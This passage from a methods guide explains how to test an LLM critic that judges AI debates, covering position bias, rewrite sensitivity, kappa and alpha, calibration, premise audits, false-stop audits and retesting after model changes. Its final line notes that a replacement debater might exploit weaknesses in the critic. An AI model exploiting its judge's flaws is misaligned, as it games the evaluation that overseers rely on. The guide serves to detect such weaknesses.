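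The tester should turn off caching, which can return a stored reply instead of a new reading. The tester should also spread the readings over several days, because the AI company Scale reports that results from an identical test varied by as much as 10–15% from day to day. Scale also reports that using three critics with differently worded prompts cut the variance by at least half. Both findings come from a company blog post with few details, so readers should treat the exact figures with some caution.

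Averaging repeated readings makes a critic's scores steadier but does not remove consistent errors. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found that repetition made 12 critics' scores of school essays more consistent, but on most of the essay sets the critics were still less accurate than a second trained human.

### Step 2: Swap the order of the sides

The critic reads each debate twice, once with each side first. If the debaters take turns instead of writing at the same time, the tester has to rerun each debate with the other side opening, so the results will also reflect differences between the speeches.

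Suppose 50 of 200 verdicts flip. In 40 of those debates the critic chose whichever side came first, and in 10 it chose whichever came second. If order had no consistent effect, the flips would split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

(40 − 10)² / (40 + 10) = 18.

This is a chi-squared statistic. A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 18 about once in 45,000 tests.

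The 25% flip rate is well above the 7% from rereading alone, so noise could explain only about 14 of the 50 flips.

*Reliability without Validity* recommends checking that the first side's share of wins is within 10 points of 50% before trusting a critic whose verdicts are very consistent. The critic in this example would pass, because the first side wins 230 of the 400 readings, or 57.5%. The share stays close to 50% because each of the 150 stable debates gives one win to each position. A quarter of the critic's verdicts still depend on order, so the tester should also report the flip rate.

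Repeat readings alone would not reveal a critic's position bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias but also the highest repeat-reading score, 0.992, of the 16 critics tested for consistency.

### Step 3: Rewrite the speeches

A critic's verdict should stay the same when a rewrite changes only length or style, but it should change when a small edit changes the right answer. Testers often check only the first, which a critic that always gives the same verdict would pass.

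*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven critics that decided whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. With cut-offs chosen to preserve at least 90% of verdicts after harmless rewrites, the critics kept 94.5% on average. But they changed only 31.9% of their verdicts when an edit changed the right answer.

The critics' detection rate was 12.1 percentage points higher for edits that widened a claim than for edits that made it more certain. For example, changing "may improve performance in this basin" to "in all basins" widens the claim, while changing it to "substantially and consistently improves performance" makes it more certain. In the clinic debate, a critic with this weakness might miss the difference between evidence that the reminders *may* explain the fall and evidence that they *do*.

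Suppose a tester pads the losing side's speeches in 100 debates without adding any facts, and 6 verdicts change. About as many would change if the critic only reread the original speeches, so there is no sign of length bias. In another 100 debates, the tester reverses a decisive fact, for example by changing the share of patients signed up for reminders from 2% to 82%. If only 32 verdicts change, the critic is missing most of the facts that should decide the debates.

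People should confirm that each rewrite does what the tester intended. Chen and colleagues used human annotators for this and required at least 75% agreement. They also used different model families to write the edits, check them and judge the results, so that no model tested itself.

Rewritten speeches should appear equally often in each position. In Soumik's first set of formatting tests, the formatted answer always came first, so an apparent preference for formatting could have been a preference for the first answer. Soumik later added pairs in the opposite order to separate the two preferences.

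### Step 4: Compare verdicts with known answers

The tester now runs the critic on debates whose answers are known, or on which experts have already given a verdict. Suppose the results for 100 debates are:

| | Claim is true | Claim is false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic upholds it | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Critic rejects it | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The critic agrees with the answers 75% of the time. But a critic that upheld 60% of claims at random would also agree fairly often, with probability

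0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.51.

Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the critic achieves:

*κ* = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.49.

With only 100 debates, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0.32 to 0.66. The table also shows that the critic upholds 82% of true claims but rejects only 67% of false ones, a difference that kappa does not measure.

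Kappa and the agreement rate should be calculated from the same debates. *Reliability without Validity* reports that its best critic on the MT-Bench benchmark had 84.9% agreement but a kappa of only 0.51, and attributes the gap to chance agreement of about one third. That much chance agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The agreement rates leave out pairs that people called ties, and the kappas probably include them, which could explain much of the difference between 0.77 and 0.51.

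#### Choosing a benchmark

A critic that does well on one benchmark may do poorly on another. In the same study, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 critics on MT-Bench, which records human preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where the better answer is objectively correct.

Debate benchmarks mostly test whether a critic can judge how well people argued. *Debatrix* (2024) introduced PanelBench, which contains competition debates and 100 online debates whose winners were chosen by users' votes. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 631 opening speeches, each of which 15 people had rated from 1 to 5. Some of the models agreed with individual raters as closely as the raters agreed with one another. A critic could do well on either benchmark and still pick the wrong side of a factual question, so a system that checks facts needs test debates about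 claims already known to be true or false.

The test set may also contain surface cues to the correct answers. Chen and colleagues built predictors that used only surface features of the text, and these reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. In RewardBench, the shorter answer was correct in 59.7% of pairs. A tester can check for such cues by calculating how often a simple rule, such as "pick the longer case", gives the right answer. If the rule is right in 65% of the debates, a critic with 65% accuracy may not be using the arguments at all.

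#### Agreement on graded scores

Cohen's kappa in its basic form treats every disagreement as equally serious. With side scores, a difference between 7 and 8 should count for less than one between 2 and 8. Krippendorff's alpha allows for this, and it also works with more than two raters and with missing scores:

*α* = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

For numerical scores, disagreement is the average squared difference. Suppose an expert gives four speeches 8, 6, 4 and 2, and a critic gives them 7, 6, 5 and 2. The squared differences are 1, 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.5. Across all pairs of the eight scores, the average squared difference is 9.71. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.5/9.71, or 0.95.

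If the critic instead gives 5, 4, 3 and 0, alpha falls to 0.63, although the critic still ranks the speeches in the same order as the expert. Whether the lower alpha matters depends on how the system uses the scores. If a critic takes two points off every speech, speeches will rarely reach a fixed passing mark, but the gap between the two sides won't change.

Harshness often varies between real critics and between the kinds of speech they score. Sunkavalli's 12 critics had similar correlations with human scores, but their average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Sternlicht and colleagues found that Qwen-72B, a strong critic, scored human speeches about as people did but scored speeches written by the old model GPT-2 almost two points lower than people did. Harshness that falls mostly on one kind of speech changes the gap between the two sides' scores.

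### Step 5: Check the critic's confidence

A critic is well calibrated if it is right in about 80% of the debates where it states 80% confidence. To check this, the tester groups verdicts by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

| Stated confidence | Debates | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60% | 0 points |
| 90% | 100 | 75% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of debates in each group. Here it is 7.5 points. But a rule that stops at 90% confidence would use only the second group, where a quarter of the verdicts are wrong. The tester should therefore check calibration when the rule would stop a debate, as well as across all rounds.

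The Brier score is the average squared difference between the critic's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. In this example it is 0.225. A critic that always stated 50% confidence would score 0.25, so this critic's confidence adds only a little information.

*Reliability without Validity* left out calibration because most providers don't reveal token probabilities. A tester can still ask the critic to state a probability. That is the right number to check, since a stopping rule would often use it.

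### Step 6: Audit the premise labels

A critic can reach the correct verdict from wrong premise labels. If the clinic claim is false because the reminders caused the fall in misses, a critic could still judge it false by wrongly deciding that misses never fell. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.08) between human ratings of how comprehensive a model's legal reasoning was and whether the model predicted the outcome correctly.

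Experts should label a random sample of premises without seeing the critic's labels or the verdict. For each premise, they need to decide whether the evidence settles it and, if so, whether it is true or false. If the critic marks a true premise as established without adequate evidence, it is right by luck.

Suppose the experts find 100 premises that the evidence settles and 100 that should stay open. The critic marks 90 of the settled premises as resolved, so its sensitivity is 0.9. It correctly leaves 70 of the others open, so its specificity is 0.7. In this sample, 30 of the 120 premises it marked resolved, or 25%, should have stayed open. The tester should also count how often the critic marks an established premise as refuted, or the reverse, because that error can directly reverse a verdict.

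A single impression may affect several of a critic's labels. Sunkavalli found that when a critic scored several aspects of an essay in one reply, its scores were more alike than the essays justified. Asking for each score in a separate call halved this effect. The same change may help with premise labels, although it requires more calls.

### Step 7: Let some stopped debates continue

To measure false stops, the tester randomly chooses some debates in advance. When the stopping rule would end one of them, the system saves the verdict and lets the debate continue to its maximum length. The debaters shouldn't know which debates were chosen.

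If the saved verdict was wrong and the final one is right, the debate counts as a false stop. The tester should also count debates in which the verdict went from right to wrong.

If an audit of 100 debates finds no false stops, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is still about 3%, because at that rate the chance of seeing none is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. For *n* audited debates with no false stops, the limit is roughly 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 debates without a false stop. The limit is higher for subsets of the sample. If only 20 of the audited debates stopped after the first round, finding no false stops among them still allows a rate of about 14%.

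When the correct answers are unknown, the tester can still finish the stopped debates and count how many verdicts change. Every false stop involves a changed verdict, so the share that changed is an upper limit on the share of false stops in the sample. Some verdicts will change only because the critic is noisy, which the tester can check by having the critic reread the stopped transcripts. If rereading changes 7% of verdicts and finishing the debates changes 8%, the extra rounds probably made little difference.

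### Step 8: Correct the rates that the system reports

Suppose the system now reports that it has resolved 60% of premises in new debates. With the sensitivity and specificity from the premise audit, the tester can estimate the true share:

(0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%.

An example with 100 premises shows why this works. If the evidence settles 50 of them, the critic correctly marks 45 of those as resolved and wrongly marks 15 of the other 50, for a total of 60.

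*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which comes from medical screening, along with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the critic's error rates. With 100 expert labels of each kind, the margin in this example is about ±9 points, no matter how many new premises the critic labels. The correction still works if new debates contain a different share of settled premises, as long as the critic's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

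The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for one whose labels carry no information. Dividing by *J* magnifies any error in the numerator, so an error of 3 points becomes 5 points when *J* is 0.6 and 30 points when *J* is 0.1.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that corrected scores can rank two models in the wrong order when the correction assumes a critic has the same error rates for both. Two critics graded two models' answers to biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but the corrected estimates put it 33 points behind with one critic and 22 points behind with the other, because both critics were much worse at judging the more accurate model's answers. In a debate system, the tester should estimate error rates separately for each type of debater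 and subject before comparing debaters.

The correction applies only to overall rates. It can't identify which premises the critic labelled wrongly, so it doesn't make any single verdict safer.

### When nobody knows the answer

Many debates are useful because nobody knows the answer. Repeated readings, swaps and rewrites can still test the critic in these debates, because they compare it with itself. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* uses two such checks: whether a critic's preference between two answers is stable, and whether its preferences fit a single ranking. If a critic prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of those preferences must be wrong. With one small Qwen model, instability rose from about 0.13 on easier questions to 0.38 on harder ones, while changing the temperature had almost no effect.

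A tester can also create debates whose correct answer the tester already knows. For the clinic question, a program could generate appointment records in which the tool cuts missed appointments by 10% and the reminders cut them by 20%. The debaters and critic would see the records but not the program. A critic should have to pass this test, but passing isn't enough to trust its scores, because invented records may be tidier than real ones.

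The remaining option is to compare the critic with experts, but their disagreements limit what the test can show. If each expert is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, two experts agree on only 82% of yes-or-no questions. A perfect critic would agree with either expert on 90% of questions.

In the study of legal reasoning, three people rated each answer but barely agreed, with an alpha of 0.09. The AI critics agreed with one another more, with an alpha of 0.41, but they correlated with the average human rating at only 0.16 to 0.33. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* concludes that the critics shared a pattern that people didn't. That may be true, but the human average was also a poor standard. By the usual formula for averaging raters, even a perfect critic would have correlated with it at only about 0.48.

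Discussion can produce a more stable standard. In Rwanda, pairs of clinicians rated each answer separately, then discussed any scores more than one point apart. Williams and colleagues dropped the 18 cases in which the clinicians couldn't resolve a disagreement. The resulting consensus of local clinicians could still be wrong, and removing these cases makes the test easier than real use. A tester should report the critic's results alongside how closely the experts agreed before discussion, and keep the disputed cases as a separate group.

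### Testing again after a change

These results apply only to the models, prompts and settings in the test. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that the scores shifted in every pair, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. One model also became unavailable during the study.

A small fixed set can catch many of these shifts. Rescoring the same 20 essays detected four of the five, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. A small set can be enough because each item's new score is compared with its own old score. Suppose a new critic scores the same 20 debates an average of 0.6 points higher, and the changes have a standard deviation of 1. The *t* statistic is 0.6 / (1/√20), or 2.7, which is above the usual significance cut-off of 2.1.

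A newer or larger critic may not be a better one. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive sizes or versions of two model families. Only one of the six upgrades, from a very small Qwen model to a slightly larger one, brought a statistically significant improvement, and it did so on two of the three datasets used for these comparisons.

McNemar's test can also compare a new critic with the old one. If the new critic corrects 20 of the old one's mistakes in 200 debates but makes 12 new ones, accuracy rises by four points. The test statistic is only (20 − 12)² / 32 = 2, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

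The system should store every raw reply as well as the final verdict. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, a small critic's accuracy rose by 31.7 points after it debated a stronger one. But the program recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read the critic's first verdict, so some of the gain may have come from more readable replies rather than better judgment. The program didn't save the replies, so they can't be checked.

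The tester can run a new critic on the saved test debates without new expert labels. Replacing a debater means holding new debates, having experts label the new premises, and repeating the stopping audit, even if the critic hasn't changed. The known answers to the claims still hold, but the new debater will write different speeches, raise different premises, and perhaps exploit weaknesses in the critic that the old one didn't.
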